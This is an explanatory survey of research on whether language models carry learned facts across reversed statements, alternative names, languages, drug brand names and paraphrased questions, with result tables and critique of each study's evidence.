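| Fine-tuning text | Name-first facts | Description-first facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Original and reversed, names kept intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Original and reversed, random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

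Keeping names intact hardly helped with the description-first facts, where the model has to produce a description. Descriptions are long phrases, and the name detector doesn't keep their words in order, while random segments often do.

Golovneva and colleagues also used the method to train a model with 1.4 billion weights from scratch. They trained it on one trillion tokens in both directions and compared it with a model trained on two trillion tokens in the normal order, which took the same computation. With names kept intact in 5% of the reversed text and word-by-word reversal in the rest, the model named a celebrity when given a parent's name 3.6% of the time on its first attempt, against 0.9% for the ordinary model. With ten attempts, the figures were 10.4% and 3.9%. The improvement is clear but starts from a very low level, so it is weak evidence of how much a large model would gain.

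Reversal helps on standard tests if a developer has run out of text but not computing power. The model trained with random segments averaged 48.8% on nine of these tests, compared with 47.5% for an ordinary model trained once on the same trillion tokens. An ordinary model that had seen twice as much text did slightly better, at 49.4%. The model that did best on celebrities averaged only 47.6%. Its method also requires a program to find the names, and the researchers used it on only a small part of the data because the program was so demanding to run.

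A test on biographies shows that the benefits of reverse training depend closely on the training text. The biographies described 100,000 invented people and always began with the name. After ordinary training, models recovered no full names from a person's details. After reverse training with names kept intact, they recovered 99.0% of names when given all six details but 0.0% when given only the birth date. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other details, so the model is trained to predict it from all of them together and never from one alone.

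### Predicting any part from any other

Kitouni and colleagues change the training objective instead of the text. They use bidirectional training, which hides parts of a text and has the model restore them from what remains on both sides. BERT, a model from 2018, was also trained this way, but with a fixed share of the tokens hidden, typically 15%. Kitouni and colleagues draw a new share between 0% and 100% each time.

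The difference matters because names often consist of several tokens, and the model can use any visible part of a name as a clue to the rest. If each token has a 15% chance of being hidden, the chance that all five tokens of a name are hidden together is 0.15⁵, or about 1 in 13,000. If the share of hidden tokens is drawn at random instead, the chance rises to 1 in 6. Models trained in this way also learn to fill in texts that are almost entirely hidden, as they must when they write something new.

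In a test with short codes instead of facts, this method scored 100% in both directions, while ordinary training scored 100% forwards and 0% in reverse. Training with a fixed share of the text hidden scored about 21% in both directions, so it removed the asymmetry but still got most answers wrong. On biographies of 10,000 invented people, the new method recovered 68% of full names from the birth date alone. Golovneva and colleagues' reversed biographies gave 0.0% on a similar task, though with ten times as many people. Random hiding probably helps here because it sometimes removes the name along with most of the other details, so the model has to predict the name from the few that remain.

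Kitouni and colleagues also checked whether models wrongly reverse one-sided relations such as "Alice likes Bob". They used chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C, so a model had to keep the two neighbours of B apart. Models trained in the ordinary way, with added text in which the names were swapped, made wrong inferences in 44% of cases. When the researchers marked the swapped text with special tokens, these errors disappeared and accuracy rose to 100% in both directions. Random hiding produced the same results without special tokens.

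The gains were much smaller on real text. For the WikiReversal test, the researchers trained small models with 100 million weights on Wikipedia passages. Models trained with random hiding answered 7.9% of the reverse questions correctly, compared with 4.3% for next-token prediction, but 11% of the forward questions, compared with 14%. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a much larger model, in the ordinary way. It scored 21% on forward questions and 5.2% on reverse questions. Its reverse score had been about the same at the start of fine-tuning, so it learned almost nothing in that direction from the passages.

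Training also takes longer. On the invented biographies, reverse accuracy kept improving for many times the number of passes that forward accuracy needed to reach 100%. Kitouni and colleagues consider this the main drawback, because guessing a distant word from a few visible ones is far harder than predicting the next word from all the words before it.

### Why masked diffusion models do better

Masked diffusion models use the same kind of training on a much larger scale. They write text by starting with a row of masks, which are placeholders for hidden tokens, and filling them in over several rounds. *A Theoretical Analysis* compared two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with three next-token prediction models. It fine-tuned all five on facts in one direction and tested them in the other. The facts came from the parent–child pairs of the original reversal experiments and from T-REx, a collection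 of facts about entities and their relations. The table gives reverse accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Trained from parent to child | Trained from child to parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream-7B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen 3.5, a recent model trained in reasoning, did no better than the older ones. The diffusion models had an advantage, but they were less accurate in the trained direction. When trained from parent to child, LLaDA scored 76.7% and Dream 62.0% in that direction, compared with 99.0% for Qwen 3.5. Dream may have done worse than LLaDA on T-REx because its developers built it from a model trained on next-token prediction, though the experiments don't test this.

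*A Theoretical Analysis* points out a gap in the usual explanation that diffusion models succeed on reversed questions because masking trains them to predict in both directions. Masking "A is B" can produce "[mask] is B", which trains the model to predict A to the left of B. A reversed question has the form "B is [mask]" and requires the model to predict A to the right of B, which no masked version of "A is B" trains it to do. The objective alone therefore explains neither why diffusion models succeed on reversed questions nor why those questions should be hard for them.

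The paper finds the missing link in how these models handle position. In a one-layer model, the contribution of B to the score for A is

α × Y

where Y is the stored strength of the link from B to A, and α is how much attention the masked position pays to B. In the method that LLaDA and Dream use to represent position, called RoPE, a token's position affects α but not Y. Training on "[mask] is B" strengthens Y, and "B is [mask]" uses the same Y, so the model can answer the reversed question if it still pays enough attention to B. Left-to-right training on "A is B" strengthens only the link from A to B, which is a separate number.

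To test this, the researchers trained one-layer models on pairs of letters in one order and changed only how the models represented position. With sequences of ten tokens, all the masked models scored over 98% in the trained order. In the other order, accuracy was 11.5% for a method that mixes position into the stored content, 43.1% for RoPE, and 99.8% for ALiBi, which only adds to the attention scores a fixed bonus or penalty based on distance. A one-layer model trained to predict the next token scored 99.8% in the trained order and 0.0% in the other.

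This experiment partly supports the training-signal view. Reverse accuracy was zero without masked training, so the objective matters a great deal. But with the same objective and text, it ranged from 11.5% to 99.8% depending on the design of the network, so the training signal can't be the whole cause.

For large models, the evidence is less direct. As LLaDA learned forward facts, the probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily, and its attention to the known name was similar in both orders, as the theory predicts. Dream showed the same pattern more weakly. But the proof for RoPE covers only a one-layer model and assumes a statistical relationship between vectors that the paper doesn't claim holds in real models. The theory also doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child", or what would stop it from reversing a relation such as liking, where the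 reverse may be false.

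## Does a fact learned under one name or language reach the others?

The reversal curse concerns a single statement read backwards. A model that could reverse every statement it had learned might still get Jack Back's occupation wrong, because it may have learned that fact only under another name. Translation makes this harder, because it also changes the rest of the question and sometimes the alphabet.

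### One fact under several names

The Guetta example comes from RedirectQA, which Nishida and colleagues built from Wikipedia's redirect pages. Anyone who looks up "NYT" lands on the article "The New York Times", and editors label many redirects by type, such as pseudonym, initialism or misspelling. The researchers picked 33 types that clearly give another form of the same name and combined them with Wikidata facts covering 16 relations, such as occupation and place of birth. This gave them 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair ask for the same fact, but one uses the standard name (the article's title) and the other uses a redirect.

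The researchers removed redirects that matched the name of another Wikidata entry, so few errors should come from names that several people share. But nearly a thousand redirects are just surnames, and some of those could confuse a human reader too.

They tested 13 models: four sizes of Pythia (410 million to 12 billion weights), four of OLMo 2 (1 to 32 billion), two small OpenSciRef models, Qwen3 30B-A3B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. None of these is close to the strongest models of 2026. Every model tested sometimes answered correctly under one name and wrongly under the other. The models were most consistent when the names differed only in accents, capitals, punctuation or other details of spelling, and least consistent with aliases and abbreviations. Common errors, such as misspellings, generally fell in between. Initialisms were especially hard, while long forms of a name were easier,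 possibly because they often contain words that help identify the subject. Larger models in a family tended to be more consistent, with some exceptions. The pattern was much the same when the researchers reworded the questions.

Changing one letter of a name can change a model's answer. Pythia-12B correctly called Stan Coveleski a baseball player, but answered "actor" when the question misspelled his name as "Covaleski". It also answered "actor" for Jack Back, so "actor" may be its default guess for unfamiliar names.

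Sometimes a model gives the correct answer for an alias but not for the standard name. Pythia-12B, for example, correctly identified the sport of the soccer player José García Castro only under the name Pepillo II. Nishida and colleagues conclude from such cases that the name Wikipedia's editors prefer is not always the best one for retrieving a fact from a model. That is plausible for someone known mainly by a nickname, but "soccer" is also a fairly safe guess for any athlete with a Spanish-sounding name, and a test that scores one answer per name can't distinguish a guess from a recalled fact.

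### How often the training text uses each name

If a model stored its facts separately under each name, its accuracy on Jack Back should depend only on how often its training text mentions "Jack Back", not "David Guetta". Nishida and colleagues tested this on the ten models whose training text is public. They used a program that links names in a text to Wikipedia articles to count how often each name appeared and how often the person or thing it refers to was mentioned under any name.

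The two counts tend to rise together, so the researchers calculated partial correlations. These measure how closely accuracy follows one count after removing whatever the other count explains. Here are the results for the largest Pythia and OLMo 2 models:

| Model | Name in the question | All mentions of the entity | Mentions under this name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Standard | 0.148 | −0.009 |
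| Pythia-12B | Alternative | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Standard | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Alternative | 0.065 | 0.114 |

Models are more accurate about an entity under an alternative name when the entity is mentioned more often overall, even when the alternative names being compared are equally common. This wouldn't happen if models stored facts strictly separately for each name. But accuracy also depends on how common the alternative name itself is, which it shouldn't if every name gave equal access to one shared set of facts. Nishida and colleagues conclude that models only partly share facts between names.

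The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. A partial correlation of 0.146 corresponds to about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The linking program also makes mistakes. If it misses many mentions of an alias, the entity's total count may partly reflect the alias's true frequency, which would make separate storage look like sharing. The analysis excludes names the program never found, so only 4,284 of the 30,560 fact-name combinations remain for the Pythia models. Many of the rarest aliases, where sharing is most in doubt, are therefore missing.

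The study also doesn't settle whether a model had learned that an alias belonged to the subject. The researchers asked only Pythia-12B about this directly, and its replies don't match its behaviour on the facts. It confirmed only 31% of true spelling variants, the type of name that models handled most consistently, but 46% of long names and 50% of initialisms, even though initialisms caused far more inconsistency. A missing link between alias and subject may well explain the answer about Jack Back, but this test can't show that missing links explain why some kinds of name are harder than others.

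### Teaching a model an alias

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing what a model reads about each name. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), several of whom helped discover the reversal curse, made an early attempt in *Taken out of context*. They invented seven chatbots with one task each and fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of them. Some documents said that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and others said that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. The researchers then asked "Latent's AI assistant" a question in English. To pass, the model had to reply in German without writing out any reasoning, even though no document mentioned both the company's assistant and German.

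The seven tasks require out-of-context reasoning, and the best model, LLaMA-13B, scored only 9% across them. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 scored about 2% on prompts that named the chatbot directly.

Part of the difficulty was unrelated to aliases. With the name "Pangolin" in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% after training on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot, and 17% after training on 300 paraphrases instead. The models were much better at recalling what a chatbot does than at doing it, so the 9% reflects trouble with acting on a description as well as with linking two names. However, with one of the prompts, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the test questions when the prompt gave only the alias, which is hard to explain unless they had linked the two names.

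In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) took questions and answers about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings. A separate document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra. After fine-tuning on both kinds of document, Pythia-2.8B answered new questions about an alias better if its training text had included a correct definition. So it could use a definition from a separate document to answer questions about the alias.

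Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. One tag always marked true definitions and the other false ones. When the researchers later trained the model on definitions of new aliases, it made more use of the definitions with the reliable tag. The effect was small but significant, and it suggests that how firmly a model links two names can depend on the source of the definition.

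The order of the names mattered more. The model was very poor at identifying the person behind an alias when the definitions gave the person's name first. This is the reversal curse again, and it could be a serious problem for ordinary aliases because reference works tend to introduce them in that order, as in "David Guetta, also known as Jack Back". A model could be trained on this sentence many times, learn to produce "Jack Back" after "David Guetta", and still fail to identify Jack Back. However, these results come from a small model and an artificial format, and large training sets often contain both orders.

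Facts that researchers write directly into a model's weights usually reach the subject's other names more easily. *SUIT* (2025) compares three editing methods on 100 edits from the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues. With AlphaEdit and SUIT, the new fact reached the subject's other names in every test. With the older MEMIT, it did so in only 13.1% of tests, and MEMIT also destroyed most of the facts that the edits should have left alone. None of the methods succeeded when the question replaced the name with a description, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" for Prince. As in the earlier results on this benchmark, the tests used only names by which the model already knew the subject. The results therefore show that an edit made under one name can reach another that the model already links to it, but they show little about how a model learns that link.

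### Why one mechanism gives both right and wrong answers

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ask why models sometimes draw correct conclusions from newly learned facts and sometimes make things up. They study two facts about one person rather than two names for one person, but their explanation is also relevant to aliases.

They fine-tuned five models on invented people from five cities. The training text gave everyone's city but the language of only 20% of them, and the models had to supply the language of the rest. In one version, each city had its real language, so people in Paris spoke French. In the others, the pairing was arbitrary. For example, people in Paris might speak Japanese, or a person's profession might determine their favourite colour.

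The table gives the average position of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 means that the model always ranked it first.

| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, code | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
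| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models did very well on the real languages, presumably because they already knew facts such as which language people speak in Paris. They also learned most of the arbitrary pairings, sometimes from only four people per pairing. A model that guessed among the five languages would average 2. Seventeen of the twenty arbitrary results are better than that, but Qwen 2 7B did much worse on two of the pairings.

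Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary conclusions hallucinations, which seems a little harsh, since every example in the training text supported them. The models treated a coincidence in the text much like a real connection.

The paper explains this with a one-layer model and gradient descent's preference for weights with a small nuclear norm, the same property that the identity bridge relies on. In a simplified case, two people live in Paris and two in Tokyo, and the text gives the language of only one person in each city. The table shows how much more strongly each person's name supports the right answer than the answer for the other city. Training requires this difference to be at least 1 wherever the text states the fact, but does not constrain *w*.

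| | City | Language |
|---|---|---|
| People whose language is in the text | 1 | 1 |
| People whose language is missing | 1 | w |

The nuclear norm of these four numbers is

√(3 + w² + 2|w − 1|)

As with the two married couples, the norm is √5 if *w* is 0, meaning the model makes no prediction about the missing languages, and only 2 if *w* is 1. The calculation doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it applies equally to professions and colours.

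Gradient descent favours a small nuclear norm here because the model stores its facts in the product of two matrices and training adjusts both. If training adjusts a single combined matrix, gradient descent instead favours a small sum of squares. That sum is 3 when *w* is 0 and 4 when *w* is 1, so training does not push the model to fill the gap. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, only the model with two matrices made the inference.

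The rows could also be "David Guetta" and "Jack Back", and the columns "French" and "DJ". If a model had learned that both are French and that Guetta is a DJ, the same pressure would push it towards calling Jack Back a DJ. The paper doesn't test this, and in real text the many French people with other jobs would counter the effect. But two names that share many facts could become linked even if no sentence equates them. The model might therefore be right about Jack Back only because the two names share facts, and the same process could lead it to confuse two different people with similar lives.

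### The same question in six languages

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same internal features for several languages, but this doesn't guarantee that it can use a fact in all of them. *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs* (Arora, Merugu et al., 2025) reports that Claude v1 Instant, a much older model, dated the founding of Timbuktu to the 5th century in English, 1087 in French and 1100 in German. One version of the test translated the question, and the other kept it in English but asked for the answer in another language. The model's English answer was the 5th century in one version and about 1400 in the other. Because the answer varied even in English, this example alone is weak evidence about the effect of language.

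In the full test, the researchers translated 88,334 factual questions about well-known entities from English into five languages and switched off random sampling. Claude v3 Sonnet, one of the five models tested, judged whether the answer to each translated question contradicted the answer to the English original. The researchers did not check whether either answer was correct. The table gives the share of questions on which the two answers conflicted.

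| Model | French | Spanish | German | Portuguese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 Instant | 31.4% | 32.7% | 30.8% | 32.0% | 56.3% |
| Claude v2 | 22.2% | 22.5% | 21.8% | 22.9% | 47.0% |
| Claude v3 Sonnet | 21.0% | 21.2% | 20.6% | 21.5% | 43.5% |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 37.2% | 34.7% | 50.9% | 34.0% | 52.7% |
| XGLM-7.5B | 43.0% | 42.5% | 38.7% | 41.7% | 57.5% |

When Claude v3 Sonnet received the question in English and only had to answer in Hindi, the conflict rate fell from 43.5% to 28.6%. Much of the conflict therefore seems to come from reading the question in Hindi, or from retrieving the fact afterwards. Some of the remaining conflicts would probably also occur between two English wordings.

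The researchers then trained XGLM-4.5B on questions and answers about 2,063 invented entities, a quarter of them in each of English, German, Hindi, and Hindi written in Latin letters. Facts carried over best between English and German, less well between English and Hindi in Latin letters, and worst between English and ordinary Hindi. Conflicts were significantly more common than for real entities, which suggests that some of the agreement on real entities comes from texts in several languages repeating the same facts.

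One result raises a problem for Budding's view that similar vectors are enough for a shared representation. Arora and colleagues took German questions on which a model's answer conflicted with its English answer, and replaced German tokens with their English counterparts until the two answers agreed. They started with the tokens whose vectors were furthest from the English ones. Often the answers agreed only after they had also replaced tokens whose vectors were already very close. For these models, having a vector close to the English one was not always enough to retrieve what the model had learned in English.

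A different answer in another language isn't always a mistake, however. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, discuss a survey about a person who has never skied but has studied textbooks and videos. Only 19% of English speakers said that this person knows how to ski, compared with 68% of Japanese speakers who answered in Japanese. When the survey described someone who had gained the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training, 79% of English speakers but only 17% of Japanese speakers said that this person knows how to sing. The usual Japanese translation of "know how" apparently doesn't mean quite the same thing, so a model might be right to answer yes in one language and no in the other. Such a difference in meaning wouldn't justify giving different dates for the founding of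 a city.

### Facts that only one language records

Questions about famous entities can't show whether a model transfers a fact from one language to another, since it may have learned the fact separately in each. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. Of the 12 Wikipedias, for example, only the German one has an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German films. The researchers wrote 384 questions from such articles with the help of a model, translated them into the other languages, and had people check the results.

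They report two scores. The overall score is the share of questions that a model gets right in both the source language and the language of the question. The transfer score is the share of facts the model knew in the source language that it also got right in the other language.

| Model | Overall | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6% | 62.3% |
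| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Even the best models failed to recall about a third of the facts they could recall in the source language when the language changed. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the overall score kept rising with almost every increase in size, but the transfer score levelled off at around 14 billion weights. The largest models mostly recalled more facts in the source language and were not much better at using them in other languages.

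The alphabet made a large difference. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian, which are unrelated but both use Latin letters, and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. This may partly be the alias problem again, because "Tobias Meister" looks the same in a German and an Indonesian question but is written in different characters in a Japanese one. The better transfer between English and Hindi written in Latin letters fits this explanation, although changing the alphabet changes much more of the text than the names.

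Tests with hints support the same conclusion. Gemini 2.0 Flash transferred 62.3% of facts without a hint and 64.4% with a general hint to use knowledge from other languages. Naming the source language raised this to 70.0%, and giving the title of the original article raised it to 75.8%. With the article itself in the prompt, the score was 96.0%. The model could read a text in one language and answer in another, so its main difficulty was retrieving the fact from its weights.

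The test's weak point is its assumption that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in the rest of that language's training text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) avoids this assumption by controlling the training text. The researchers took a model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text with every mention of certain entities removed, so any facts the model produced about them in Persian had to come from English. The model's transfer score was 39.9%, and the researchers concluded that some of the English knowledge was available in Persian but most was not.

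Whether a fact carries over between languages can also depend on the kind of fact. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), researchers trained small models from scratch on invented languages. One model answered perfectly across languages when the answer was a year, but not when it was a city, even though it got every city right in the language it had learned them in.

Newer models can recover some of the lost facts by changing language before they answer. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast, on the ECLeKTic questions. Compared with answering directly, reasoning in the language of the question improved accuracy by 6 percentage points, and translating the question into English first improved it by 9. The gain was 15 points when the models first considered where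 the fact came from and then chose a language themselves. This brought accuracy on questions asked in a language other than the fact's source language to 53.1%, slightly more than the 51.0% they reached when told to use the actual source language.

Since the prompts added no facts, the models must have stored many answers that they failed to give at first. The same method raised scores by 16 points on a second set of questions, about entities with Wikipedia articles in every language tested. The training data probably contained these facts in the language of the question, so changing language must help recall in general, not only recall of facts learned in another language. The newest of the six models dates from 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 may lose less between languages.

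### Brand and generic drug names

Most drugs have at least two names. Sertraline, an antidepressant, is also sold as Zoloft, and nearly everything true of one is true of the other. *Language Models Are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, a 2024 study known as RABBITS, swapped brand and generic names in medical test questions and found that models were sensitive to the change.

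This matters because doctors and patients tend to see different names. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) looked at how chatbots name drugs when recommending mental health treatments. Of the responses that mentioned sertraline under either name, 16.5% used "Zoloft" when the user was a clinician, 29.2% for a caregiver and 35.3% for a patient. For lisdexamfetamine, which treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the brand name Vyvanse appeared in 67.1% of responses to clinicians and 85.0% of those to patients. If a model answers less accurately when a question uses a drug's brand name, patients who pick up that name from a chatbot and use it in their next question could get worse answers than their doctors.

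More than a fifth of the chatbots' responses about sertraline used both "sertraline" and "Zoloft", but that doesn't show that the chatbots would give the same warnings under either name.

Drug names also complicate the comparison, because a generic name often contains information about the drug. The ending of "amoxicillin", for example, marks it as a kind of penicillin. *What's in a Name?* (2026) reports that models assigned invented drug names with a familiar ending to the matching class of drugs, and some even treated "tablecillin" as a plausible medicine. In multiple-choice questions, larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B relied on these endings more than models with 7 billion weights did. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models also too readily infer the ingredients of Chinese medicines from their names.

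A model may correctly infer a drug's class from the ending of its generic name without having stored anything about that drug, and then fail under a brand name that lacks the clue. This would look like a failure to carry a fact from one name to the other, even though the model never stored the fact. Questions about doses or interactions would make a better test, as long as the ending of the name doesn't give those answers away too.

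## Do models know that two wordings are equivalent and fail to use it?

A model that answers a question correctly when it says "sertraline" but not when it says "Zoloft" may never have learned that they are the same drug. This explanation is less plausible for ordinary words, such as "novel" and "book", because they appear so often in training text. A model that fails on only one of two everyday wordings may not have learned that they are equivalent, may have learned it but not used it, or may have no stable answer under either wording.

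Much of the research on reworded questions goes back to ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank statements that expresses the same facts in several ways. Elazar and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) and found that the models of the time often gave different answers when a fact was reworded.

### Right answers lost and gained

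Faghih and colleagues repeated this kind of test with models that write their answers freely. They took questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). They used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases, instructing it in some prompts to change the structure of a question, for example by reordering its clauses, and in others to use a tone, such as formal or casual. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.

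They then compared each model's grade on the original question with its most common grade across the wordings. The table shows the percentage of originally right answers that were not right by the most common grade, and the percentage of other answers that became right.

| Model | SimpleQA, lost | SimpleQA, gained | TruthfulQA, lost | TruthfulQA, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.3% | 7.2% | 5.8% | 13.5% |
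| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 3.6% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.5% | 1.6% | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32.6% | 0.7% | 10.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.4% | 0.5% | 21.1% | 8.5% |

GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions right as originally worded. When the questions were reworded, it got 11.3% of those wrong and 7.2% of the others right. Each of these groups is a little over 4% of all questions, so its accuracy hardly changed. It was more stable in mathematics, losing only 1.9% of its right answers on GSM8K.

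The gains matter because many benchmark questions are probably in the models' training text. A model that had only memorised the published wording would lose right answers when the wording changed but wouldn't gain any. Faghih and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

They also conclude that models often have knowledge they fail to retrieve. When GPT-4.1 didn't answer a question correctly as originally worded, it answered at least one paraphrase correctly 20.4% of the time on SimpleQA and 44.8% of the time on TruthfulQA. They argue that lucky guesses can't explain this, because a model guessing the capital of France, for example, would have thousands of cities to choose from.

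That argument seems too quick. A model that doesn't know an answer rarely chooses among thousands of candidates. It may have narrowed them down to two or three, and each paraphrase (there were about eight per question on GSM8K) gives it another attempt. Without random sampling, an identical prompt should always produce the same answer. But if two candidates are almost equally probable, any small change to the prompt could change which one the model gives, even if it doesn't affect how the model understands the question. Comparing paraphrases with trivial changes, such as an extra space, would help to separate this effect from differences in understanding.

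A follow-up experiment doesn't settle whether models know that two wordings are equivalent either. The researchers had seven models write several paraphrases of each SimpleQA question before answering it, and six of them then gave more right answers. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of all questions, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. Among the questions it attempted, the share it got right fell from 19% to 15%. Most of its apparent gain in knowledge could therefore come from guessing more often. For GPT-4.1, the share of attempted questions answered correctly rose by about one percentage point.

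### A model that failed on its own paraphrases

GPT-4.1-mini, one of the 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested, knew that the wordings were equivalent. It wrote the paraphrases and then judged whether each could be used interchangeably with the original question, and the researchers kept only those it accepted. They did not set out to test whether each model knew this.

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1-mini answered 82.0% of the questions correctly under at least one wording but 48.9% under all wordings. So on about a third of the questions, it succeeded with one wording and failed with another, although it had accepted every paraphrase as equivalent to the original. The same happened on 14% of the SimpleQA questions.

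Faulty paraphrases can't explain much of this, since human reviewers agreed with 98.0% of the judgements they checked on TruthfulQA and 96.9% on SimpleQA. Grading errors may explain some of it. Four models graded each answer, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed, including both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-3.5. This makes careless errors less likely, but a borderline answer could still get different grades under different wordings.

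GPT-4.1-mini is therefore unlikely to have failed in most of these cases because it didn't know the wordings were equivalent. But it was given both questions when it judged equivalence and only one when it had to answer, so nothing prompted it to consider the other wording. To answer consistently, it would have needed to process both wordings through a common internal cause, as Davies's causal systematicity requires. A model can evidently recognise an equivalence when asked about it without being built so that the equivalence governs its other answers.

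### Agents that leave the book on the shelf

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) separately tests whether models know that two wordings are equivalent and whether they use that knowledge. The models acted as agents, carrying out tasks in a series of actions, in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. They had up to 50 steps to follow an instruction such as "put a book in sidetable". The agents could see only what was in front of them, so they had to walk around and open drawers to find things.

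The researchers wrote 29 kinds of paraphrase for each of 226 instructions. Some reworded the request, as in "could you put a book in the sidetable?" Others added words to the object names, as in "hardcover book", or replaced the names, as in "put a novel in the end table". Success rates fell by between 21% and 52% of their original level, depending on the model. The next table separates the results by what happened to the object names. All three columns include instructions with a reworded request.

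| Agent | Names unchanged | Words added | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 24B | 76.5% | 72.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.5% | 72.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with GiGPO | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with StraTA | 89.6% | 85.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained with GiGPO | 78.3% | 67.2% | 18.2% |

GiGPO and StraTA are reinforcement learning methods, in which a model practises a task and training reinforces the actions that lead to success. The agents were trained with these methods on ALFWorld, using a small set of fixed instruction templates. They did better than the larger models when the instructions kept the original names and far worse when the names changed.

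The researchers tested whether this narrow training had erased the models' knowledge of synonyms. They asked each model which of the 82 object labels in ALFWorld matched each of the 111 replacement names from the instructions, and they worded the question five ways. Random guessing would have been right 1.2% of the time. The models with 7 billion parameters chose the right label nearly 80% of the time, and those with 1.5 billion about half the time. Reinforcement learning barely changed these scores. The names that the 7-billion-parameter models missed under all five wordings were mostly rare expressions, such as "range eye" for a stove burner. The researchers conclude that these gaps are too few to explain the drop in performance.

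A rough calculation supports them for the 7-billion-parameter models. Most instructions name two objects. If a model has a 78% chance of knowing each replacement name, it knows both about 61% of the time. Even if an agent fails whenever it doesn't know one of the names, an agent that succeeds 89.2% of the time with the original names should succeed about 54% of the time with the new ones, but the GiGPO agent succeeded only 12.1% of the time.

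The same calculation leads to the opposite conclusion for some of the smaller models. If a model knows half the names, it knows both names in a quarter of the instructions, which would give the smaller GiGPO agent a success rate of about 20%, close to its actual rate of 18.2%. Missing knowledge might therefore explain nearly all of its failures and those of one other 1.5-billion-parameter agent, but two others of that size did much worse than their knowledge of the names would predict.

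The researchers also checked whether the agents ever found the objects. When the object was in view and the instruction used its original name, the trained agents picked it up in more than 90% of the steps where they could have. When the instruction used a synonym, they did so in only 20% to 56% of those steps. So an agent could correctly say in a quiz that "novel" meant the book, yet fail to pick up the book it needed when it was in view.

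Kim and colleagues explain this as a failure to bind the words in an instruction to objects the agent has seen. In the quiz, the model sees every label and only has to choose the best match. In the household, it can't tell whether "novel" refers to the book in front of it or to something in a drawer it hasn't opened. This uncertainty is partly reasonable, because not every book is a novel. The two words are equivalent here only because ALFWorld has no other object that "novel" could mean, and the agent can't know this until it has searched the rooms.

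Some of the replacement names were also questionable. After three people checked a sample of 328 instructions, the researchers counted nine as faulty or ambiguous, including "wipe" for a cloth and "cackleberry" for an egg. All nine were among the roughly one-third of instructions that contained a replaced name, so the error rate for that group was about 8%. This is far too low to explain the fall from 89.2% to 12.1%.

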